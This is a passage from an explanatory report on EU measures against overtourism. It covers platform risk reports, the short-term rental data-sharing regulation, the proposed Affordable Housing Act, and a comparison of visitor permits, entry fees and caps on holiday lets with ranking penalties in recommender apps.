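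Open Terms Archive's *DSA Systemic Risks Reports Archive* lists risk reports from Booking.com for 2023, 2024 and 2025. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) compares the first reports from many platforms. It says Booking.com's report focuses on reviews and discrimination, and lists its weakness as a "narrow scope beyond reviews". Overtourism is therefore unlikely to have been a main topic in that report, though such a short summary can't rule out that residents are mentioned there or in the two later reports. The archive also includes Google Maps but not Airbnb, which suggests that Airbnb does not have to produce such reports.

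### Data and housing law

A separate law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1028, covers short-term rentals and aims to give authorities essential information for their policies (official summary, EUR-Lex). It has applied since 20 May 2026 (EU Construction Platform, *Common EU rules on data sharing for short-term accommodation rentals*, 2026). Platforms must share data such as guest stays and nights booked, but only in countries that choose to apply the system (The Brussels Times, *Online rental platforms face tougher checks as EU data-sharing laws debut*).

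The regulation has no rules for ranking and, as Conventus Law points out, does not harmonise the limits cities place on rentals. But it could make other measures much easier to check. A city that asked platforms to promote quieter districts could compare nights booked before and after, across several platforms, without relying on figures each company chose to publish.

The European Commission proposed the Affordable Housing Act on 9 September 2026. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Affordable housing act* (2026), it would let authorities restrict short-term rentals in "areas under housing stress". An area would qualify if house prices were at least eight times incomes, that ratio had risen over the past decade, and there was no sign of relief over three years. An area with €300,000 homes and €40,000 incomes would have a ratio of 7.5 and fail the test, however many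 holiday flats it had. Authorities could not restrict rentals because of noise, since the only permitted aim is affordable housing. Homes that owners live in and let out occasionally would be exempt.

*EU proposes more restrictions for Airbnb, holiday rentals* (Sexton, 2026) adds that cities would first have to show that holiday rentals had done major harm to housing for at least three years. CCIA Europe, a lobby group that represents Airbnb and others, objected that cities would police their own compliance.

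It is unclear whether the proposal would help cities. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation Affordable Housing Act* (2026) presents it as a remedy for legal uncertainty. *Location, Location, Justification* (Blommaert, 2026) argues that the proposal and the EU court's recent decision in the Smartflats case together make restrictions considerably harder to impose. According to Wolters Kluwer, that case began when a Belgian company tried and failed to register tourist accommodation in Brussels. Both views could be right, since clear conditions help cities that meet them and hurt those that don't. In mid-November 2026, the European Parliament and the member states still had to agree on the text.

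### Permits, fees and caps

Cities can also limit tourism directly, without changing any recommender.

| Measure | What it limits | Effect on people who ignore the app | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the ranking | What users see first | None | Tourists and rival platforms can bypass it |
| Permits for a site | People inside at one time | They need a permit too | Works only where staff can control access |
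| Entry fee | People unwilling to pay | They pay too | Deters poorer visitors most |
| Cap on holiday lets | Flats available to tourists | Fewer flats to choose from | Tourists can stay in hotels or come for the day |

Permits are the most reliable way to enforce a fixed limit on visitors. With 600 permits and a guard at the gate, the old town in the earlier example would stay within its limit even if half the tourists ignored the recommender. An entry fee has a less certain effect on visitor numbers, but unlike a shadow price inside a ranking, it raises money that could go to residents.

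The Los Angeles County study mentioned earlier is good evidence for caps on holiday lets. The 2 per cent fall in rents there is over a hundred times the rise that Airbnb's new ranking model might have caused, by the earlier rough calculation. The comparison is uneven because it sets severe restrictions against a single software update. Still, a city whose main problem is rent should probably start by limiting the number of holiday lets.

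Tenants would gain from such a cap, but people who live beside a crowded square might not. After Amsterdam restricted holiday lets, total tourist nights there continued to grow.

Direct limits and recommenders can also work together. If the old town gave its permits to whoever arrived first, it would turn away many of the people who most wanted to see it. An app could prevent much of this by suggesting the valley beforehand to people who would least mind going there instead, while the permits enforced the limit.
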